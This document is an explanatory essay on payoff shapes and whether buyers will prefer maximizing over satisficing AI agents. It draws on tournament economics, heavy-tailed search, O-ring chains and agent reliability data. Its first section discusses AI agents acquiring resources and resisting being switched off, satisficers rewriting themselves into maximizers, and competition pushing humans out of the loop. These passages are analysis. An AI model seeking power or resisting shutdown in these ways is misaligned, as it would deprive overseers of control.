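# Economic domains where extra performance keeps paying, and the demand for maximizing AI agents

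## What convex payoffs are and why they bear on AI agents

In economics, a payoff is what a piece of work earns, and jobs differ in how much more they earn when someone does the work better. A routine tax return that reports the right income, claims the usual deductions and arrives on time earns nearly all it can, and ten more hours of checking would turn up little. A multinational's return is different, because a cleverer structure can keep saving money. Choosing a drug candidate also has no obvious limit on the gains from doing it better. A company that can take only one compound out of thousands into human trials gains from every improvement in its guess about which one will work, because most candidates fail and one success can pay for many failures.

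The difference matters for artificial intelligence because companies now sell AI agents. Unlike chatbots, which only answer questions, agents carry out tasks by taking actions on their own, such as running code or placing orders. Some AI safety researchers would like agents to have limited goals and to stop once they have done enough. With tax returns, buyers lose almost nothing if the agent stops there. But if the most valuable work is more like choosing drugs, buyers may have a reason to prefer agents that don't stop.

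### Concave, convex and threshold payoffs

A payoff is concave over a given range of performance when each equal gain adds less than the one before, and convex when each adds more. A threshold payoff is flat except for a single jump at a pass mark. The table gives an invented example of each, with effort in equal units and a maximum payoff of 100.

| Units of effort | Concave payoff | Threshold payoff | Convex payoff |
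|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 0 | 4 |
| 2 | 75 | 0 | 16 |
| 3 | 88 | 100 | 36 |
| 4 | 95 | 100 | 64 |
| 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Suppose a worker stops after the third unit. That forgoes 12 points out of 100 on the concave job, none on the threshold job, and 64 on the convex job. Now suppose each unit costs the buyer 10 points. The buyer does best with three units on the concave or threshold job, but with all five on the convex job, even though the first two units cost 20 points and bring in only 16. A buyer who could afford only two units of the convex job should buy none. If the price drops to 6 points, the buyer of concave work adds a fourth unit, while the buyer of threshold work still buys three.

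A linear payoff lies between concave and convex, with every unit adding the same amount. Extra performance still adds value on a linear payoff, and also on a gently concave one, where each unit adds less than the last. So "more is always worth something" is a weaker claim than convexity, though the two are easy to confuse. A payoff can also be convex over only part of its range. The threshold column is convex from one unit to three, where the payoffs are 0, 0 and 100, and flat from three onward. Real payoffs eventually flatten too. For example, a drug can't sell to more patients than have the disease.

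### The unit on the horizontal axis

Whether a payoff is convex depends on the scale used for the horizontal axis, and quality can be measured on more than one scale. A system that improves from 90 to 99 percent accuracy has gained nine percentage points and cut its errors tenfold. The same payoff has a different curve depending on which of these measures is used. The social scientist Herbert Simon (1955) remarked in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* that, for many purposes, a theory of choice only needs to rank outcomes from worse to better. Such a ranking can't establish whether a payoff is convex, because rescaling the axis can turn a convex payoff into a concave one without changing the ranking.

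A payoff that is convex in quality can be linear or concave in effort. For example, let the payoff be the square of quality, V = q². If quality grows with the square root of effort, q = √e, then V = e, which is linear in effort. If quality grows only with the fourth root of effort, then V = √e, which is concave. In general, the curvature of the payoff in effort is V″(q)·q′(e)² + V′(q)·q″(e). The first term is positive when the payoff is convex in quality. The second is negative when extra effort adds less and less quality, as it often does. The payoff is then convex in effort only if the first term outweighs the second.

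Hours, dollars and compute (the amount of calculation a task uses) have less of this problem, because the second dollar is the same size as the first. They are also what a buyer of AI chooses when deciding how long to let an agent run, how many copies to start, and how much to pay for a stronger model. So from here on the horizontal axis shows effort, spending or compute wherever the evidence permits. Where researchers have measured only quality or rank, payoffs they find to be convex on that scale may not be convex in dollars.

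### Agents that stop and agents that do not

A maximizing agent always prefers a higher score on its objective and has no threshold at which it stops searching. It does not have to find the best option, and in hard problems it usually won't. A satisficing agent accepts the first option that reaches a set threshold and stops searching.

The second idea comes from Simon, who was attacking the "economic man" of the textbooks, who surveys every alternative and picks the highest attainable point on a scale of preferences. Simon saw no evidence that people do this when they face complicated choices. The 1955 paper instead gave each option a payoff of 1 if it was satisfactory and 0 if it was not, and ended the search at the first option scoring 1. The word "satisficing", a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", followed a year later. In one of Simon's examples, a homeowner regards $15,000 as an acceptable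 price for a house. Simon gave two answers to the objection that $25,000 is still better than $16,000, even if both are very satisfactory. Offers may arrive one at a time, so the seller has to accept or refuse each before seeing the next. Or the value of money to the seller may level off so sharply that a pass-or-fail payoff is a fair approximation.

The second answer rests on a strong assumption, that payoffs are concave. Where they are convex, stopping at "good enough" can forfeit most of what the work could earn. The first answer doesn't depend on the shape of the payoff curve, and neither does Simon's broader point about the effort of calculation, which he illustrated with chess. Eight moves by each player allow about 10²⁴ legal sequences, but in two positions Simon tried, searching for a clearly won outcome meant examining fewer than 100 lines.

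*Satisficing* (Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs, 2022), a survey of more than sixty years of research, makes a similar distinction. Satisficing is typically inferior to optimizing when a decision-maker knows the options and their probabilities, but it can outperform more complex strategies when nobody can list the possible outcomes in advance, or when the problem is too large for any person or computer to find the best option. The second group includes common problems such as scheduling and capital budgeting. A convex payoff therefore weakens the case for stopping early but doesn't settle the question, because nobody can compute the best action in much of the work that pays best.

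Safety researchers care about stopping points for a different reason. For nearly any objective, more money, computing power and time help raise the score. An agent that always gains from a higher score therefore always has a reason to acquire resources and to resist being switched off, since it can score nothing more once it is off. An agent with a limited goal has less reason to do either. Many plans can also meet a target such as "at least this much", so a designer can choose among them on other grounds, such as how little disruption each would cause. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x-risk* summarizes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's version of this worry, in which the dangerous systems combine advanced capability, planning and an accurate understanding of what power over people would bring. In Carlsmith's model, the incentives to build such systems are strong, and building ones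 that do not seek power is much harder than building ones that do.

However, a stopping point may not hold by itself. *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (Stuart Armstrong, 2011) considers a satisficer, an agent that aims only for its expected score to reach a target, that can rewrite its own code. A maximizer with the same goal would have an expected score at least as high as the satisficer's. The satisficer could therefore reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer, which may be simpler than working out a plan.

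A reader of Armstrong's post supplied a case in which a satisficer can reach its target only by rewriting itself as a maximizer. Sally wants an expected nine paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, she can take nine or refuse them and get ten. As a satisficer, she would take the nine, so her expectation before the toss is 8.5, below her target. If she becomes a maximizer before the toss, she will hold out for ten, which raises her expectation to exactly nine. Other readers objected that a satisficer already above its target has no reason to change, and that an agent able to commit to a whole strategy in advance could plan to refuse the nine without rewriting itself. Both objections seem right. Armstrong's title overstates the result, which is that nothing in a satisficer's goal counts against becoming a maximizer. That is still a problem for designers, who have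 to specify how the agent may reach the target as well as what the target is.

Another question is whether anyone is building maximizers. In a 2023 forum discussion, *Can we evaluate the “tool versus agent” AGI prediction?*, one participant discussed an old thought experiment in which a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the room to be more certain that the cauldron is full. The participant noted that ChatGPT doesn't behave this way and interprets requests with ordinary common sense. Another pointed out that "fill the cauldron" only requires a satisficing solution, and that a model trained to imitate people understands this. A third replied that none of this matters if someone trains a desperate planner with a simple goal. The usual explanation for why anyone would do so is competition.

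### Gwern's argument from competition

In 2012 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, proposed that advanced AI could take the form of a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores several routes, displays the best one and leaves the driving to the user. A tool in this sense reports the action it calculates would score highest, while an agent takes that action. The independent researcher Gwern replied in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016) that tools would lose to agents, for two reasons.

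A human in the loop can limit how much a better AI improves the whole system. Speeding up one step of a process helps only until the other steps take up most of the time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a high-frequency trading system, no improvement to the software can make the whole system more than twice as fast, and a rival without the person will win the trades. As the AI gets better, keeping the person sacrifices more performance. Gwern's other example is "advanced chess", in which people played with computer help. Grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. Later they picked among the machine's suggestions, and from around 2007 human mistakes, including slips of the mouse, increasingly decided games.

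The other reason is that acting makes a system more intelligent. A system that can choose which data to learn from, how long to compute and which experiment to run next will learn more than one that can't. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, but it reached superhuman strength only after playing against itself. Gwern adds a short proof that an agent can do at least as well as a tool, and sometimes better, because it can always decline to act. The proof assumes the agent has enough data to learn when acting is useless, and that data takes resources to collect. Gwern also grants that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow or stop adoption, and points readers to a 2019 report by Eric Drexler, who argued that narrow tools would win economically.

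Gwern's prediction has mostly held up. A participant in the 2023 discussion already judged it to be ahead, as companies hurried to turn text generators into agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online companion to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the commercial explanation that agents make business sense and users want them. In October 2026, *The EU's next chapter in AI is agentic* (Hale, 2026) reported an OpenAI study that found agent use rising across Europe, though still behind other markets.

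*Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), a RAND report, models one economy in which AI only assists people and another in which AI agents can replace workers and researchers. From 2025 to 2045, the economy with agents grows 3.8 percentage points a year faster on average (the median gap is 2.6) and ends up about 3.6 times as large. To make up for forgoing agents, the economy without them would need other benefits, such as safety or stability, worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times a year's GDP. Much of this follows from the model's assumptions that tools can grow no faster than the human population allows and that agents are safe. The results are therefore a fair measure of how tempting autonomy would look if nothing went wrong.

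Gwern and Sytsma write about autonomy, which is separate from maximizing, so neither shows that buyers want maximizers. An agent that files ten thousand tax returns without supervision, and stops work on each as soon as it is correct, is fully autonomous but satisfices. Conversely, Karnofsky's tool picks the top-scoring route but takes no action, so it maximizes without being autonomous. Getting from "agents beat tools" to "maximizing agents beat satisficing ones" requires a further premise, that an agent that keeps going earns noticeably more than one that stops. This premise fails in concave work but may hold in convex work. If it does, and convex work is also the most valuable, demand for maximizers would be strongest where agents are most capable and the stakes are highest.

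That claim raises three questions. The first is where payoffs are convex. Several mechanisms can make them so, including heavy tails, where a few extreme cases make up much of the total, and contests, where the payoff depends on beating rivals. These mechanisms do not all reward the same kind of performance. The second question is how much of the economy has convex payoffs. They would put a great deal of pressure on how companies design agents if they covered a large share of it, but little if they were limited to a few niches. The third is whether a convex payoff requires a maximizing agent. A buyer might get most of the gain from a satisficing agent with a very high threshold, or by having a limited system produce many candidates and keeping the best. Researchers have also proposed quantilizers, which pick at random from the best fraction of a trusted set of actions, and agents that avoid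 large risks. If one of these alternatives earns nearly as much as a maximizer, a convex payoff gives the buyer little reason to insist on a maximizer.

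## Three reasons extra performance keeps paying: quality, rank and variance

A payoff can be convex because of quality, rank or variance, and a film studio can profit from all three. A better film draws a larger audience, and the studio can put it on more screens. A film that comes first at the box office gets publicity that the runner-up doesn't. A studio that commissions fifty scripts only has to film the best one. The studio would spend its money differently in each case, on improving one film, outdoing a particular competitor or commissioning more scripts.

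### Quality: better work gets more to work with

Suppose a manager's ideas raise the output of each person on the team by q dollars. With a team of 50, the manager is worth 50q, which is a straight line. Multiplying quality by a fixed number makes a payoff steeper without bending it. The bend appears once the company can give better managers more people. If coordinating a team of m people costs cm²/2, a company that chooses the most profitable team size gets

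V(q) = max over m of [qm − cm²/2] = q²/(2c)

from a team of q/c people. At c = 20, a manager who adds $1,000 per person should get 50 people and earns the company $25,000. One who adds $2,000 should get 100 people and earns it $100,000, four times as much.

The upward bend doesn't depend on the particular cost formula that produces the square. For any team size, the payoff is a straight line in q. The company picks the team size whose line is highest at the manager's q, and the upper edge of a set of straight lines never bends downward.

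The labor economist Sherwin Rosen built several models of this kind, which McLaughlin (2020) surveys in *Sherwin Rosen*. In one from 1982, better managers lead larger teams and their pay rises with talent at an increasing rate, although the time they can give each person limits team size. Choosing between jobs has a similar effect. In a simple case, pay rises with ability at a constant rate in each job, but faster in management than in production work. People take whichever job pays them more, so earnings across the workforce are convex in ability even though pay within each job is linear.

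Customers can multiply the value of good work as team members do. In Rosen's model of superstar markets, for example, one performance reaches a large audience. In a long chain of tasks that must all succeed, each step multiplies the value of the others. In all these cases, the supply of whatever multiplies the work, such as staff, customers or other good steps, limits the payoff. A payoff that is convex in quality may not be convex in effort.

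### Rank: pay depends on beating someone

Companies often promote a vice-president to president, and the new president's salary may triple that day even though their skills are about the same as the day before. In *Rank-Order Tournaments as Optimum Labor Contracts*, Lazear and Rosen (1981) explained the raise as a prize that gives everyone lower down a reason to work hard.

In their model, two workers compete. The winner gets W₁ and the loser gets W₂. Each worker's output is μ + ε, where μ is skill, which the worker has paid to acquire, and ε is luck. The higher output wins, by however small a margin. Worker j therefore beats worker k whenever j's advantage in skill is larger than k's advantage in luck, which happens with probability

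P = G(μⱼ − μₖ).

Worker j's expected pay, net of the cost of acquiring skill, is W₂ + (W₁ − W₂)·G(μⱼ − μₖ) − C(μⱼ), where G(x) is the probability that the difference in luck is below x and C(μⱼ) is the cost of the skill.

If luck follows a bell curve, G is S-shaped. The table shows an example in which the winner's prize is $100 larger than the loser's and skill is measured in standard deviations of the difference in luck. The last column gives the average gain from a bet that is equally likely to raise or lower a worker's performance by one unit.

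| Lead over rival | Chance of winning | Gain from one more unit of skill | Average gain from the bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.1% | $2.10 | $1.00 |
| −2 | 2.3% | $13.60 | $5.70 |
| −1 | 15.9% | $34.10 | $10.30 |
| 0 | 50.0% | $34.10 | $0 |
| 1 | 84.1% | $13.60 | −$10.30 |
| 2 | 97.7% | $2.10 | −$5.70 |
| 3 | 99.9% | $0.10 | −$1.00 |

A worker who trails by three units gains about $2 from closing the first unit of the gap, $14 from the second and $34 from the third. The payoff is convex until the worker catches up and concave after that. A worker who already leads by three units gains almost nothing from extending the lead.

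These gains leave out the cost of skill. Once it is included, the curvature of worker j's payoff is (W₁ − W₂)·g′(μⱼ − μₖ) − C″(μⱼ), where g is the bell curve for the difference in luck and g′ is its slope. The first term is positive for a worker who is behind. The second always reduces convexity, because each further unit of skill costs more than the last. A trailing worker's net payoff is therefore convex only if the prize is large enough or luck is small enough. This convexity was a technical obstacle for Lazear and Rosen, because when luck matters too little, their model has no equilibrium in which each worker settles on one level of investment. They concluded that contests are feasible only when chance is a significant factor.

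Luck also determines how much a small lead is worth. If each worker's luck has standard deviation σ, the slope of the curve where the workers are level is (W₁ − W₂)/(2σ√π), so halving σ doubles the value of a slight advantage. With no luck, the S-shaped curve becomes a step, and any lead wins the whole prize.

Lazear and Rosen showed that a company could get the same effort by paying a bonus for beating a fixed standard. Such a threshold payoff turns into the same S-curve once luck affects who passes. But a worker who is comfortably above a fixed standard gives up little by stopping there, while one who is comfortably ahead of a rival is safe only until the rival catches up. In the model, the two workers end up equally skilled and each wins half the time, however much effort they both put in.

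The last column of the table suggests a way to look for the S-curve in data. Bets help those who trail, most of all those slightly behind, and hurt those who lead. Genakos and Pagliero, in *Interim Rank, Risk Taking, and Performance in Dynamic Tournaments*, found that professionals just behind the leaders took greater risks. *Risk taking and performance in multistage tournaments* found that weightlifters, who must announce the weight before each attempt, took more risk the lower they stood, down to sixth place, and then became cautious toward the bottom. *Strategic Mutual Fund Tournaments* (2024) found that funds leading at mid-year cut their risk relative to funds in the middle.

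Other results fit less well. *Evidence gathering under competitive and noncompetitive rewards* (2024) reviews work in which less able chicken producers chose riskier methods, as the curve would predict, but also a laboratory experiment in which players failed to take the highest level of risk when it was their best choice in theory. *Leading effect vs risk taking in dynamic tournaments* used a natural experiment in two-game soccer ties and found that teams behind took hardly any extra risk. These disagreements concern how people respond to the curve, which follows from the rules of the contest and the distribution of luck. A player who ignores it therefore gives up expected winnings.

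### Variance: the buyer keeps the best and discards the rest

Commissioning a new design can become more valuable when its possible results vary more, even if their average stays the same, because the company can discard a bad one. Suppose a company has a design worth $50,000 and commissions another. If the new design is certain to be worth $50,000 too, it adds nothing. If it is equally likely to be worth $30,000 or $70,000, the company will use the better of its two designs, which will be worth $60,000 on average. If the two possibilities are $10,000 and $90,000, that average rises to $70,000.

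This is a case of Jensen's inequality, which the Danish mathematician Johan Jensen proved in 1906. For any convex function f and any uncertain quantity X,

E[f(X)] ≥ f(E[X]),

where E means the average over the possible outcomes. In the example, f(X) is the larger of X and $50,000. It is flat up to $50,000 and rises from there, so it is convex. For a concave function the inequality runs the other way, which is why the leader in a tournament should avoid bets.

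Jensen's inequality applies to any convex payoff, so spread is also valuable to a company whose payoff is the square of quality, or to a worker who trails in a tournament. We therefore can't tell from an appetite for risk alone which source is at work. In the variance case, each design is worth exactly its quality and no rival is involved, so the payoff is convex only because the buyer can throw away the failures.

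A buyer who can discard failures can try many times and keep the best result. How much the best of n tries improves as n grows depends on the upper tail of the distribution, meaning how common very high values are. *Economies of Extremes* (de Treville, Petty and Wager, 2014) contrasts two extreme cases. If values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, there is little reason to keep looking after finding one close to 1. If they are like lottery winnings, the expected best grows almost in proportion to the number of tickets. The next table gives figures for three distributions.

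| Distribution of values | Expected best of 100 | Expected best of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform, from 0 to 1 | 0.990 | 0.9999 |
| Normal, in standard deviations above the mean | 2.51 | 3.85 |
| Pareto, with minimum 1 and exponent 1.5 | 58 | 1,243 |

The expected maximum of n uniform draws between 0 and 1 is n/(n + 1). The normal distribution has no such simple formula. Gwern's *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists 2.508 standard deviations above the mean for 100 draws, and the numerical integral in Cook (2026), *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, gives about 3.85 for 10,000. If test scores have a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 15, going from 100 candidates to 10,000 raises the expected top score from 138 to 158. Raising it to 175, five standard deviations above the mean, would take around two million candidates.

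A Pareto variable with minimum 1 exceeds any higher value x with probability x^(−α), where α is the tail exponent. At α = 1.5, a value ten times as large is about 32 times as rare, and at α = 3 it is a thousand times as rare. A lower exponent therefore means a heavier tail, with more of the total in a few extreme cases. The variance is infinite when α is 2 or less, and the mean is infinite when α is 1 or less.

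For α above 1 and large n, the expected best of n Pareto draws is about Γ(1 − 1/α)·n^(1/α), where Γ is the gamma function, which extends the factorial. At α = 1.5, Γ(1 − 1/α) is about 2.68. Multiplying the number of draws by k therefore multiplies the expected best by k^(1/α), a rule that de Treville and colleagues extend to any distribution whose upper tail thins out in the same way. With α = 1.5, a hundred times as many draws multiplies the expected best by 100^(2/3), or about 21.5. Individual searches vary widely around these averages. With 100 draws, the best value averages 58, but in half of all searches it is below 28.

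Even with a tail this heavy, the payoff is concave in the number of tries, as it is for every distribution with a finite mean. A new try adds something only if it beats the best so far, which gets harder as the best improves. Going from 100 Pareto draws to 200 raises the expected best by about 34, and going from 200 to 300 raises it by about 28. The payoff is convex in how each try turns out, which is why spread has value, but it isn't convex in spending. A heavy tail only means that further tries stay worth buying for much longer.

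How long it is worth adding tries depends on what each one costs. De Treville and colleagues summarize a 2001 model by Dahan and Mendelson in which a company pays a fixed amount to test each product concept. With a thin tail, halving the cost of a test leads the company to run twice as many, so total spending stays the same. With a heavy tail of exponent 1.5, the formula gives eight times as many tests and four times the spending. If AI agents make tries cheaper, in this model they would increase total spending on search only where the tail is heavy.

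Some measured tails are even heavier than the one in the example. *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018) covers about 1,505 experiments at Microsoft's search engine Bing, each comparing users who saw a proposed change with those who didn't. A 2019 overview, *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, uses a distribution that is close to the Bing estimates and has a tail exponent of about 1.3. Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes the Bing researchers' finding that the top 2 percent of ideas produced 74.8 percent of past gains. Bing can adopt every change that helps instead of choosing a single winner, but it still gains from spread because it can drop the changes that don't help.

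The Bing researchers concluded that when the supply of users is limited and the tail exponent is below 3, testing many ideas on few users each is better than testing a few ideas on many. A huge improvement shows up even in a small test, and the small improvements that only a large test can detect add little to the total gain. With thinner tails, testing a few ideas on many users each is better. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (2024) also recommends testing many more ideas on fewer users each, assuming that tests cost nothing. However, the power law must stop holding at some size of gain, and the 1,505 experiments provide little evidence about gains much larger than any Bing has seen.

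In the same event, rank can matter to one party and variance to another. On TopCoder, a platform for programming contests, competitors care about where they place, while a company that sponsors a contest cares about the best program. *Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) uses data from 9,661 contests in which separate groups, mostly of 15 to 20 people, worked on the same problems. Each extra competitor lowered the group's average score by about 5 points, from a mean of 283, presumably because people try less hard when they are less likely to win. The top score held up better than the rest, and extra competitors raised it on problems that combined several fields, such as geometry and graph theory, where the right approach was hard to foresee. A sponsor can therefore gain from adding competitors even if people try less hard as a result.

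| Source | How to recognize it in data | What puts a ceiling on it | What the buyer wants more of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | Earnings rise faster than quality even without rivals or repeated tries, and better workers get larger teams, budgets or markets | The cost of adding staff or customers, and the size of the market | Better work on each job |
| Rank | Pay jumps from one place to the next, the winning margin makes no difference, and a rival's improvement lowers expected pay | The size of the prize, and a lead too large for luck to overturn | A lead over rivals |
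| Variance | A few results make up much of the total, and more spread raises the payoff even when the average result stays the same | The largest value possible, the cost of each try, and the buyer's ability to spot the best | More tries, and more varied ones |

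## Reliability in long chains of tasks

Some products are worth having only if every step in making them goes right. *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993) presents a model of such work. The model is named after the O-ring, a rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components.

In the model, a product takes n tasks, with one worker on each. A worker's skill q is the share of the product's full value that survives that worker's task, on average. A q of 0.95 can describe someone who ruins one product in twenty, or someone who always takes 5 percent off the value. Leaving out capital, expected output is

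Y = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB,

where B is output per worker when nobody makes a mistake. Mistakes by different workers are independent. A company can't make up for low skill with more people, since two mediocre chefs don't add up to a good one.

Because skills multiply, good workers end up together. Suppose two restaurants each need a chef and a waiter, and in each occupation one candidate has a q of 0.9 and the other 0.5. Pairing the two good workers and the two bad ones gives 0.81 + 0.25 = 1.06 units of output, while mixing them gives 0.45 + 0.45 = 0.90. The restaurant with the good chef will therefore bid the most for the good waiter. Kremer used this to explain why secretaries at investment banks earn more than secretaries at retail banks. (Talented managers also tend to end up at large companies, but there the size of the company does the multiplying.)

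### A chain of 100 steps

If every step has the same reliability p and mistakes are independent, a chain of 100 steps succeeds with probability p¹⁰⁰.

| Reliability per step | Expected mistakes in 100 steps | Chance that all 100 succeed | Chain length with a 50% chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10 | 0.003% | 7 steps |
| 99% | 1 | 37% | 69 steps |
| 99.9% | 0.1 | 90% | 693 steps |
| 99.99% | 0.01 | 99% | 6,931 steps |
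| 99.999% | 0.001 | 99.9% | 69,314 steps |

This payoff is convex in per-step reliability, so each added percentage point raises the chance of success by more than the last. Going from 97 to 98 percent per step adds about 9 points to the chance of success, 98 to 99 adds 23, and 99 to 100 adds 63. The gains end there because the chance of success cannot exceed 100 percent.

Plotting the success rate against effort gives a different curve. Engineers often find each further "nine" of reliability about as hard to get as the last, or harder. If every tenfold cut in mistakes takes the same effort, equal amounts of effort produce the successive gains in the table of 37, 54, 9 and 1 percentage points. The success rate rises faster and faster until the agent makes about one mistake per run, where it succeeds 37 percent of the time, and more slowly after that. A buyer who has paid for 99 percent reliability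 therefore has good reason to pay for the next nine, but much less reason to pay for the two after it.

The ceiling applies to one job of fixed length. The last column shows that cutting the error rate tenfold also allows a chain ten times as long with the same chance of success. In Kremer's model, more skilled workers likewise take on products with more tasks. Buyers may therefore keep paying for reliability as they move to longer jobs.

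### Machines in the chain

Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, study what happens when machines take over some of the tasks in one person's job. Imas, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, sets out the model. A worker divides h hours among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a times the hours it gets. The company can instead rent a machine that does a task at fixed quality θ for a cost r. With no machines, the best the worker can do is (ah/n)ⁿ. If machines take over k tasks, the worker spreads the same hours over the rest, and output becomes

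θᵏ × (ah/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

In a hypothetical job with four tasks, a worker does each task at quality 1. A machine also works at quality 1 and rents for $145 per task. One unit of output sells for $100.

| Tasks automated | Quality of each remaining task | Value of output | Value after paying for machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | $100 | $100 |
| 1 | 1.33 | $237 | $92 |
| 2 | 2 | $400 | $110 |
| 3 | 4 | $400 | −$35 |

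The machines do their tasks no better than the worker did, but output rises because the worker has more time for the remaining tasks. Even two machines of quality 0.6 would raise output to $144.

Gans and Goldfarb draw three results from this mechanism. First, comparing people and machines one task at a time is incomplete, because automating one task changes the value of automating the others. Second, companies can automate several tasks at once even when machines improve smoothly. In the table, a company considering a single machine would reject it, although two would be profitable. Third, a worker's income can rise under partial automation, because their work on the remaining tasks now multiplies a larger value.

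In this model, quality is proportional to hours, so it can grow without limit. Whether quality in an actual chain has a limit depends on what it means at each step. A payroll entry can't be improved once it is correct, but a film can keep improving with a better script or better actors, which makes its chain a case of the quality mechanism from the previous section.

*Workflows and Automation* finds another reason why the gains come late. Doing one task often makes people better at related ones. When a machine can do only the first few tasks in such a cluster, workers keep doing some of them for the practice, so output barely changes. Automating the rest of the cluster raises output more.

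### Checking the result and trying again

So far a mistake has been final. Demirer, Horton and colleagues (2026), in *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work*, let a person check the result. AI carries out a run of consecutive steps, the worker inspects only what comes out at the end, and if it is wrong the AI starts over. When prompting and checking take t minutes, the expected human time is

t / (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ).

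One of the paper's examples has three steps. A person would need 25, 6 and 8 minutes to do them, and the AI succeeds at them 95, 30 and 90 percent of the time. If each step is judged separately, the person should do the first two and the AI the third, for a total of 35.4 minutes. Giving the AI all three is the fastest option, at 15.6 minutes on average, even though the chain fails about three times in four, because checking each final output takes only 4 minutes.

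Retrying can also turn the payoff from reliability from convex to concave, if checking the result is quick and accurate. Suppose a person takes five minutes to check each run of a 100-step chain, and failed runs are retried until one succeeds. At 97 percent reliability per step, the expected human time is 105 minutes. Going to 98 percent saves 67 minutes, going to 99 saves another 24, and going to 100 saves only 9 more. Without retries, the same three improvements raise the chance of success by 9, 23 and 63 percentage points.

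Returns to AI quality become convex again when better AI changes how work is divided between people and AI. In a two-step example from Demirer and colleagues, the work takes 14 minutes without AI. The company starts using AI for the easy step when AI quality, on a scale from 0 to 1, passes 0.5, and for both steps at about 0.92. Raising quality from 0.7 to 0.9 saves 1.3 minutes, while raising it from 0.9 to 1 saves 6.4 minutes. The gains from further improvement shrink between the points where the company reassigns steps and jump at those points.

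Records of AI use support the model's account of how chains form, though they don't measure the payoff curve. The steps that AI carries out are next to each other more often than chance would predict, and similar steps are more likely to go to AI in workflows where the neighboring steps do too. The model assumes that checks catch every failure, that a longer chain takes no longer to check, and that failures are independent. The evidence on agents below casts doubt on the assumption of independence.

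### Weak links across the economy

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, apply similar reasoning to the whole economy. Every task is essential, and tasks are poor substitutes for one another. Their baseline elasticity of substitution, σ, is 0.3. (At 1 or above, unlimited output of a single task would make total output unlimited.) If AI became infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of GDP, and nothing else changed, GDP would be multiplied by

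(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1 − σ)).

Software is about 2 percent of GDP, so infinite software would add less than 1 percent to GDP. Infinite productivity in a third of the economy, roughly the share paid for cognitive work, would add about 19 percent, which the paper rounds down to 18. By the same formula, GDP would be 2.7 times as large if the share were 90 percent and 7.2 times as large if it were 99 percent. The payoff therefore rises at an increasing rate with the share of tasks AI can do, but getting better at any one task adds little once that task is no longer a bottleneck.

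Jones and Tonetti estimate that if automation spreads at its historical pace, income per person in 2060 would be 13 percent above its earlier trend. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones 2026), a May update, raises that estimate to 15 percent. It also estimates that growth would reach 13 percent a year by 2040 if machines everywhere improved as fast as computers have.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026) objects that the elasticity stops mattering once the weak links no longer involve human labor. Bayesian Investor expects general-purpose robots around the end of this decade and growth of at least 30 percent by 2040. The two sides disagree about how soon machines can do the remaining tasks, but on either view the largest gains come from removing the last bottlenecks.

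### How agents fail on long tasks

METR, an organization that tests AI models, measures an agent's "time horizon", the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Task length is the time a skilled person would need. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) reports METR's results from early 2025, when leading models nearly always succeeded on tasks under four minutes but succeeded less than 10 percent of the time on tasks over four hours. Horizons had been doubling about every seven months, so those levels are long out of date, but how success falls as tasks get longer is still the relevant result for chains.

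The philosopher Toby Ord suggested in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) that an agent may be equally likely to fail in every minute of a task. This is the O-ring product with minutes in place of steps. The agent's chance of success would then fall exponentially with the length of the task, and its horizon for 80 percent success would be about a third of its horizon for 50 percent.

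Later data fit the original hypothesis less well. Hamilton (2026) fitted a more flexible curve, in which the chance of success on a task of length t is exp(−(t/s)^κ). A κ of 1 means a constant failure rate, and a lower κ means the rate falls as the task goes on. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) reports estimates of κ between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best models and about 0.37 for people. Ord then withdrew the original hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*.

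The difference is large for a buyer who needs near-certainty. Suppose an agent completes half of all eight-hour tasks. With a constant failure rate, it should be 99 percent reliable on tasks of about seven minutes. With a κ of 0.7, it reaches 99 percent only on tasks of about one minute, but it would complete 16 percent of 32-hour tasks, compared with 6 percent under a constant failure rate. These figures are extrapolated far from a fitted curve, but Hamilton also argues that even the best systems have some background rate of error on short tasks.

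A falling failure rate doesn't prove that agents become less likely to fail as they work. If half the tasks in a test are easy and half are hard, and each kind has a constant failure rate, most failures on short tasks come from the hard kind. Among the longest tasks, nearly all the successes are on easy ones, so the overall failure rate seems to decline. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* makes this point and shows that success rates across tasks can't separate the two explanations. Running an agent repeatedly on the same task can show which one is right.

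Step-by-step records test more directly whether errors are independent, and they show that mistakes cluster. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026), software engineering agents got the next step wrong 3.0 percent of the time after a correct step and 40.4 percent after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3 and 58.1 percent.

With the software figures, about 4.8 percent of all steps would be wrong in the long run. If those mistakes were independent, fewer than 1 percent of 100-step runs would be flawless, but because they cluster, nearly 5 percent would be. The O-ring product therefore underestimates the chance of a flawless run when it uses an agent's average error rate. It also greatly underestimates the chance of further mistakes once a run has gone wrong.

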